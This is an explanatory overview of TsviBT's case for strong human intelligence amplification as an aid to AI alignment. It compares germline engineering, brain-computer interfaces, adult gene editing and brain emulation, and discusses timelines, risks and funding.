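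So the argument depends mainly on shared biology, and therefore on keeping the change small. Yudkowsky told Patel that if you bred people to be nicer than anyone has ever been, other traits would change too and "weird stuff will happen to those people". Pushing intelligence past its historical range might have similar effects, including value drift. But according to the supplement, enhanced researchers would only need to be smart enough to work out how to build an aligned superintelligence, not to become anything like one.

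This approach requires an increase in intelligence large enough that people stop fooling themselves about alignment but small enough that they remain psychologically ordinary. Nobody has met a person much smarter than John von Neumann, so nobody knows whether such a range exists. TsviBT lists this as one reason to worry. Enhancement may still be preferable to AI, because a modestly altered human brain has far more in common with other human brains than a language model does, but this advantage shrinks as the alteration grows.

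### Enhanced people and power

Yudkowsky and Soares call it "entirely reasonable" to fear that a group of enhanced people might seize power. They expect the problem to be manageable if the members are visibly altruistic at the start, gain intelligence slowly, and work in an institution with good incentives.

TsviBT doesn't think anybody could restrict enhancement to altruistic people. He assumes it would be open to everyone, partly because excluding people would cause justified conflict and partly because clinics already offer embryo screening. An institution could choose which enhanced people to hire for alignment work, but it couldn't prevent the others from working for someone else. He also worries that the first large cohort of enhanced people might form a close community, fail to notice one another's errors, and persuade an overly deferential public to let them build AGI.

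He argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) that open access also has an advantage. Most people don't want anyone to gamble with everybody's life, and societies usually restrain the few who would. A technology that only a few could use would help them escape that restraint, but if nearly everyone could use it, the majority would also get better at enforcing its rules.

Uploads are harder to keep in check, because an uploaded person could make a million copies of themselves in a few hours. On the 2026 panel, Yudkowsky suggested starting with about a hundred "extremely paranoid" uploads. They would alter one member of the group, watch what happened, and proceed carefully from there.

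### Would smarter people build AGI sooner?

Several people have asked TsviBT whether his work on enhancement simply supplies AI companies with better staff. His second essay collects every reason he could find to think it does. He wrote it as an exercise in doubting himself and thinks many of the reasons are wrong or overstated, though some give him "real pause".

Money and status already attract gifted people to AI companies. Gifted people are also more useful in capabilities research than in alignment research, because capabilities researchers can run experiments to see what works, combine their ideas and pursue many projects at once. Alignment researchers first have to understand why earlier approaches fail, and experiments on existing models may reveal little about a superintelligence. TsviBT concludes that many fairly smart people would mostly speed up capabilities, while alignment would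 benefit mainly from a few extremely smart ones. Regulation might hardly speed up at all, because it depends on persuading politicians and voters who are already alive and mostly won't have been enhanced.

A halt on AI development would deal with only part of this. TsviBT separates "Red" research, which scales up proven ideas in huge data centres, from "Blue" research, which looks for new ones. Inspectors can find a data centre by its chips and electricity use. Blue research needs only an ordinary computer and a few clever friends, and it is the kind of work that brilliant people would speed up most. So even under a halt, some enhanced people might privately bring unaligned AGI closer while others worked on alignment.

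People made smarter might also become more capable without becoming wiser. TsviBT compares this to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control. A commenter on the essay pointed out that millions of people have IQs above 145, yet almost none of them work on the danger from AI. If intelligence did much to improve people's sense of what matters strategically, one would expect more of them to be working on it.

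TsviBT's first essay contains the case for the other side, including a reversal test, a form of reasoning he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Few people think making humanity less intelligent would reduce the risk. It would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the best one, so raising it would probably help. TsviBT admits this isn't a proof. His second essay suggests the argument could fail because institutions have adapted to people as they are, and a sudden change in either direction might disrupt them.

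He also expects that if millions of geniuses were curing cancer and ageing, companies would find it harder to argue that the world needs AGI. But the FAQ's author concedes that the effect would probably be modest, because many people in the industry want money or power and would find another justification.

His argument from first tries is stronger. People who only want to build AGI can fail repeatedly and learn from each attempt. Extra intelligence should help more with making the first AGI aligned, because people working on that can't rely on repeated attempts and have to get much further by thought alone. This is compatible with his view that capabilities research absorbs talent more easily, provided that enhancement produces enough people of the very highest ability. A smaller increase in intelligence, spread across many people, could do more harm than good.

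### Is there time?

The FAQ's author says germline engineering is "almost totally useless" if AGI arrives within 15 years, because the children would still be at school or only just starting work. According to one estimate in the comments on TsviBT's second essay, $200 million to $1 billion might produce the necessary technology within five to ten years. The children would then need time to grow up and train, so 25 years from now looks like an early date for them to begin contributing.

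The chance of getting that far depends heavily on a halt. The FAQ illustrates the odds with a fixed yearly probability that AGI arrives. At 5 per cent a year, the chance that it still hasn't arrived after 25 years is about 28 per cent (0.95 to the power of 25). At 10 per cent, it is about 7 per cent. If a halt reduced the yearly risk to 1 per cent, the chance would be about 78 per cent.

The author uses the same model to argue that starting early is worthwhile even without a halt. Suppose enhancement would make the world safe in 50 years, and extra effort could bring that forward to 40. The gain is the probability that AGI would have arrived in between:

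0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

That lowers the risk of extinction by five percentage points, or by about one point if the yearly probability is 10 per cent. Even one point matters a great deal when everyone's life is at stake, though the calculation assumes that enhancement is certain to succeed eventually.

The FAQ's author thinks it a mistake to be confident that AGI will come so soon, arguing that current models are skilled mainly where they have human examples to copy and are still poor at forming new concepts. The author also argues that AI doesn't speed up the most important research much, because writing code was never what held it back. Events in 2026 have weakened both points. In September, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in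 February. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed two months later, and it took more than copying. AI research may still need some idea that models can't supply, but it isn't safe for a plan that takes 25 years to depend on that.

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. The FAQ's author would probably drop germline work to join an adult programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project if one existed. Without one, they expect adult methods to take decades too. Nobody yet knows how to make an adult much smarter, and it could take months or years to find out whether each experiment had worked.

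## Why TsviBT ranks brain implants below genetic methods

An implant might make an adult smarter without connecting them to an AI. TsviBT considered that possibility in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, an October 2024 forum post comparing the ways he knew of to make people much more intelligent. He called brain-computer interfaces "weaksauce", slang for feeble, and wrote of germline engineering, "This is the way that will work." The post opens with a table that scores the methods, but TsviBT stresses that he made the numbers up, so the ranking depends on his arguments.

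### The goal and the obstacle

TsviBT wants many people whose thinking ability is seven standard deviations (SDs) above the mean, which he calls strong enhancement. In a normal distribution, about one person in a billion is at least six SDs above the mean and about one in a trillion is at least seven, so roughly eight people alive today would reach six and probably nobody would reach seven. Seven SDs would be an IQ of 205, though no test can measure a score that high.

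TsviBT chose seven standard deviations (SDs) because he thinks making AGI go well will require solving philosophical problems that the present population can't solve in the few decades available. He doesn't aim higher because larger changes to how people develop carry more risk. After a commenter told him about mice engineered to grow extra neurons, which had disordered brains and became aggressive, he reasoned that people at six SDs exist, so a brain slightly beyond that ought to work, while one at fifteen might go badly wrong. The figure is a judgement about risk, and he doesn't derive it from anything. Nobody knows how much intelligence alignment requires.

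Anyone hoping to improve the brain also has to explain why evolution hasn't done it already. TsviBT calls this constraint Algernon's law, after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose surgically raised intelligence doesn't last. If evolution could have made some change to human brains but didn't, the change probably wouldn't have helped people leave more descendants. So if intelligence is otherwise an advantage, any change that increases it must either have a drawback or be one that evolution couldn't have made.

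The law has exceptions. A brain that used more energy was a liability when food was scarce, but the extra energy use hardly matters now. Evolution could not use metal wires or radios. Selection pressure was also limited, so ordinary genomes still carry many slightly harmful mutations, and germline engineers could select much more strongly. And people may value intelligence more than natural selection favored it.

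### What would the computer do?

TsviBT's main objection to BCIs is that nobody knows how to program the computer to transform signals in ways that would help neurons think.

TsviBT considered what brain implants might do in a 2022 essay, *Prosthetic connectivity*. An implant that reads the brain saves its user from moving their hands. One that fed words into the brain would probably be about as useful as an audiobook. A built-in compass or infrared vision would be interesting, but special glasses can do much the same without brain surgery. His more ambitious ideas include a machine-learning model that reads some neurons, predicts what they will do over the next few seconds, and feeds the prediction back to the brain. He thought this might be like having a stronger cerebellum, a region that helps coordinate movement. He didn't know whether any of these ideas would make a person much smarter.

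Vision is among the best-understood brain functions, yet writing information into the visual system is still hard. Vision researcher Ione Fine, quoted in Medical Xpress (2024), said that scientists have no idea how to find the correct neural code in a blind person. Stimulating 44,000 cells one at a time and asking the patient to draw what they see would take years. People might learn to use an incorrect code instead, but Fine said there was no evidence that they could adapt to that extent.

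One commenter on the overview, who had spent years researching enhancement, thought TsviBT was underrating BCIs. Surgeons have mostly put electrodes in regions that handle movement and the senses, because they are treating patients and being careful. Nobody has connected the regions a person uses for mathematics or imagination to a computer that simulates brain tissue, so the modest results so far are weak evidence about what is possible. TsviBT agreed about the experiments, but said his view had never depended on them. He wanted an example of a computation that would make someone far better at philosophical problems, and he hadn't heard one. The lack of an example is a good reason not to build a plan around finding such a computation, though it doesn't show that none exists.

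### Connecting brains to other brain tissue

TsviBT is more hopeful about designs in which the computer does little or nothing. Neurons already organise themselves usefully when they are connected, so engineers could connect brain tissue to more brain tissue and leave the organising to the neurons. One electrode would detect a neuron firing, and a wire would carry the signal to another electrode that stimulates neurons elsewhere.

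The wire could join two distant areas of the same brain. White matter, the brain's long-distance wiring, takes up about half of a human brain but only about a tenth of a rodent's. TsviBT infers that these connections matter for intelligence and that evolution was running out of room for them. Metal wires would probably take less space. Engineers could also connect areas that normally have little to do with each other. For example, sending signals from the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning, to the visual cortex might let a person perceive patterns in their own thinking much as they perceive shapes.

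Connecting two people might take about a hundredth as many electrodes, so TsviBT thinks it is worth trying, though he isn't sure it would help with philosophy much more than conversation does. Connecting a person to neurons grown in a dish would be easier to scale up, but someone would first have to grow tissue that can think well.

The 2022 essay raises many doubts about this. The brain may already have every connection it can use. Real synapses also send signals backwards, which may be important for learning, and a simple electrode link would not carry those signals. Fine's point about incorrect codes also applies here, because a visual cortex receiving input from the prefrontal cortex would have to interpret signals of a kind it had never received.

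### Electrode damage and the missing million

Electrodes kill neurons as they go in. The number killed for each one recorded is called the butcher number, a term that Sumner Norman, in a forum comment, credits to Markus Meister. TsviBT says that current electrodes kill more neurons than they record. This hardly matters with a thousand electrodes, but in 2022 he worried that millions of them might destroy something like 0.1 per cent of the neurons in the cortex, which would be about 16 million out of 16 billion.

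In 2024 he wrote that existing implants provided fewer than 10,000 connections, and guessed that a major effect on problem-solving would need more than a million. In 2026, Neuralink's implant has a little over 1,000 electrodes, some of which don't work, so it would need about a thousand times as many to reach a million. The 2026 FAQ on whether AGI will arrive too soon for germline engineering to help suggests that each tenfold increase could take several years of research. Past progress has been slower than that. Norman cites an estimate by Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording that the number of neurons scientists can record at once has doubled about every 7.4 years. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would take some 74 years.

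A new kind of interface could beat the trend, perhaps one made of living neurons that grow into the brain. In a 2026 post about projects he would like to see, TsviBT said he wanted to hear more about transplanted interface neurons.

The commenter who defended BCIs also disputed the figure of a million. They argued that only a few hundred to about ten thousand long fibres connect one brain region to another, so half a dozen implants like today's might be enough if put in the right places. They cited the neuroscientists Burke Rosen and Eric Halgren, who estimated from brain scans that a typical pair of areas in the same hemisphere shares about 6,200 fibres, and a pair in opposite hemispheres about 1,300. TsviBT asked how so few fibres could be consistent with white matter filling half the brain. The commenter replied that the fibres are thick, so even a small number takes up a lot of space.

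Rosen and Halgren's estimate doesn't really conflict with the figure in TsviBT's 2022 essay, of more than 200 million fibres joining the two hemispheres, because there are a great many pairs of areas. An implant would need thousands of electrodes to copy the link between two areas, but millions to add noticeably to the wiring of the whole brain. TsviBT suggested in 2022 that tens of thousands might have a large effect if they joined areas with almost no existing connection. The number of connections needed is therefore a weaker objection than it first appears. A bigger problem is that nobody knows which areas to join, or whether joining them would make anyone smarter.

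### Editing adult brains and simulating them

Another way to enhance adults would be to edit genetic variants associated with higher IQ into their brain cells. TsviBT optimistically estimates a gain of two or three standard deviations at most. Many of the relevant genes have their effect before adulthood, and the periods when a child's brain learns most easily are over. The editing molecules are also hard to deliver to the brain, would miss many cells, and damage DNA.

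How far a gain of two or three SDs falls short of seven depends on who gets the treatment. About one person in 30,000, or roughly a quarter of a million people worldwide, is already four SDs above the mean. A gain of three SDs would take them to seven if it added fully to what they had. That is a big assumption, and TsviBT offers his ceiling as a rough guess, but adult editing looks better in this comparison than in one based on average people.

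Brain emulation would remove the physical limits of the skull. Engineers could run a simulated brain faster, inspect every part of it, and test changes on copies. But researchers know little about processes inside neurons that last longer than about five seconds, and TsviBT thinks these are essential to the kind of thinking he cares about. He also rates value drift as a greater danger with emulation than with any other method. The deeper brain structures that shape what people want are more varied than the cortex and harder to model, so engineers would be tempted to fill gaps with whatever seemed to work.

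He also worries that partial success could be a major advance towards AGI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* similarly argues that any partial understanding of the brain good enough to be powerful would probably end up in the hands of AI developers. TsviBT disagrees here with Nate Soares, who has proposed pursuing emulation, among other things, during a halt.

A commenter thought emulation was closer than TsviBT's table suggested, citing a 48 per cent chance by 2039 on the prediction market Manifold and a company hiring for it. Another replied that Manifold is weak evidence about anything more than a year away, because its traders have strong incentives to bet on questions that pay out soon. If emulation is closer than the table suggested, it is a more urgent danger, and TsviBT's objections to it still apply.

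### How germline engineering would work

Germline engineering, which TsviBT calls copying nature's work, doesn't require anyone to understand how intelligence works. Researchers can study large numbers of people, find the genetic variants that smarter people tend to have, and add up the small effects into a polygenic score.

He cites a score that explains more than 12 per cent of the variation in IQ. The correlation between the score and IQ is the square root of that, about 0.35, which he rounds down to a third (the square root of one ninth). If scientists could make an embryo whose score was 10 SDs above average, the expected gain in IQ would be

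10 × √(1/9) ≈ 3.3 SDs, or about 50 IQ points

A child of average parents would then have an expected IQ of 150, which is 3.7 SDs short of TsviBT's goal. Raising the average child to seven SDs above the mean would take either about 21 SDs of selection with the same score or a much better score.

However, 50 points is an average, and he only needs many people to reach seven SDs. The score leaves 88 per cent of the variation unexplained, so children with identical scores would still differ, with an SD of about 0.94 (the square root of 0.88). If their abilities followed a bell curve that far out, about one in 20,000 would reach seven SDs, or around 50 in a million. TsviBT's plan therefore depends on large numbers of parents choosing it. The FAQ adds that wisdom and good judgement are probably harder to select for than IQ and may have to arise by chance, which is another reason to want large numbers.

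Simple embryo selection, in which parents choose among the handful of embryos that IVF (in vitro fertilisation) produces, is far too weak. TsviBT describes stronger methods in *Methods for strong human germline engineering* (2025). Scientists could put stem cells through repeated rounds of meiosis, the cell division that shuffles genes to make sperm and eggs, and keep the best-scoring cells each time. They could also assemble the best chromosomes from many cells, or make many edits to one cell. In his 2024 overview, he estimates that repeated meiosis could provide more than 10 standard deviations of selection for very roughly $100,000 in a few months, if someone learns to trigger it in the lab.

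The main missing step is epigenomic correction. Chemical marks on DNA and on the proteins that package it affect which genes a cell uses. Sperm and eggs have particular patterns of these marks that an engineered stem cell lacks. Without the right pattern, even a cell with an excellent genome can't develop into a healthy baby. Scientists don't fully know the right patterns or how to produce them.

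Growing cells for months is also a problem because they accumulate mutations. *Projects that might help accelerate strong reprogenetics*, TsviBT's 2026 list of work he wants to support, says that cells pick up at least one new mutation per division, and probably more. After several months a cell line might have hundreds, compared with a couple of dozen in the sperm of a 20-year-old man. TsviBT speculates that assembling chromosomes with tiny fluid channels could avoid the months of growth, though nobody has done that either.

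TsviBT has a stake in this method. He started the Berkeley Genomics Project in 2025 to promote it and has sought donations through a Manifund appeal, *Accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses*. The appeal acknowledges that strong germline engineering may not be feasible within 5 to 20 years.

### Whether the genetic prediction would hold

The calculation assumes that the variants in the score cause higher IQ. Some may instead just be more common in families that give their children other advantages. Comparing siblings removes much of this effect, and *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* reports that it often shrinks estimates for cognitive traits substantially. TsviBT accepts that his figures would have to fall in proportion. If, say, the score explained only 3 per cent of the variation in IQ among siblings, the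 same 10 SDs of selection would yield about 26 IQ points instead of 50.

The genetic approach also depends on the effects of gene variants continuing to add up. One reader of the FAQ objected that genetics isn't like physics, where the same laws still hold when a rocket reaches the moon. In *Some reprogenetics related projects you could help with*, TsviBT notes that many scientists share this doubt. He replies that known variants would add up to tens of standard deviations if their effects were perfectly additive, so the benefits could diminish a good deal before six standard deviations became out of reach. He expects the approach to be safe because the variants are common, parents would also select for health, and developing embryos are good at correcting for small disturbances.

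He says that nobody has tested either claim. His argument for safety also assumes that the resulting trait stays within the human range, but by his own figures seven SDs is outside it. Even a child with an IQ of 150 would have a polygenic score 10 SDs above average, a combination of variants that no person has ever had.

Breeders have changed cattle and crops enormously, which is encouraging but inconclusive. They work over many generations, keep only the animals that stay healthy, and can select for different variants each time, whereas germline engineers would make the whole change at once, using a score based on today's people. TsviBT suggests making such a change in cattle and checking whether milk production rises as predicted. Researchers could also build a new score using only people who already score very high, and see whether the same variants still matter. Either test could reveal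 problems before any children were born with the changes.

### Waiting for the children

A reader of *New cause area human intelligence amplification*, a 2026 forum post, raised the common objection that genetic methods are slow because children need time to grow up. The FAQ replies that adult methods might be no faster, an argument that depends partly on how much researchers can learn from each method. Geneticists can learn from billions of living people, but someone who tries a new brain implant and waits a year has learned about one person. Scientists can test most of the cell biology behind genetic methods in animals, but they have no good way to tell whether an implant has made an animal smarter in a way that would carry over to people. Germline research also attracts money and talent because many parents want healthier children, even if they don't care about IQ.

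Another reader was surprised that the 2024 overview didn't suggest leaving the biology to a more advanced AI. TsviBT replied that researchers probably didn't need one and should start now, and that people would still have a lot of work to do. AI has become much better at research since then and might well speed up epigenomic correction. But it can't make a child grow up faster, and waiting for a more capable AI would defeat the purpose of a plan that depends on halting AI development.

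### Small gains and the 2026 funding list

In a 2026 essay, TsviBT argues against making weak enhancement, by which he means gains of less than one standard deviation, the priority, even if strong enhancement is far off. Most weak methods improve alertness or mood without raising general intelligence, they don't combine well, and their effects are hard to measure because people get better at IQ tests with practice.

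He also calculates how a small gain would affect the number of people with IQs of at least 160. If a random 10 per cent of the population gained half an SD, that number would rise about 1.6-fold. If only 1 per cent gained three SDs, it would rise about 50-fold. The larger gain has more effect here, even with a tenth as many users, because scores that high are so rare. TsviBT still says he would welcome a weak method that worked, and thinks scaling one up could be worthwhile.

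The same reasoning counts against modest brain implants, which would need surgery for each small gain. In 2026 TsviBT became one of several advisers to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on a grant round of $2 million to $4 million for human enhancement. He told applicants that he most wanted to support germline engineering. He called brain interfaces interesting but said he didn't know how to speed them up, and he asked for research into whether they could greatly increase intelligence.
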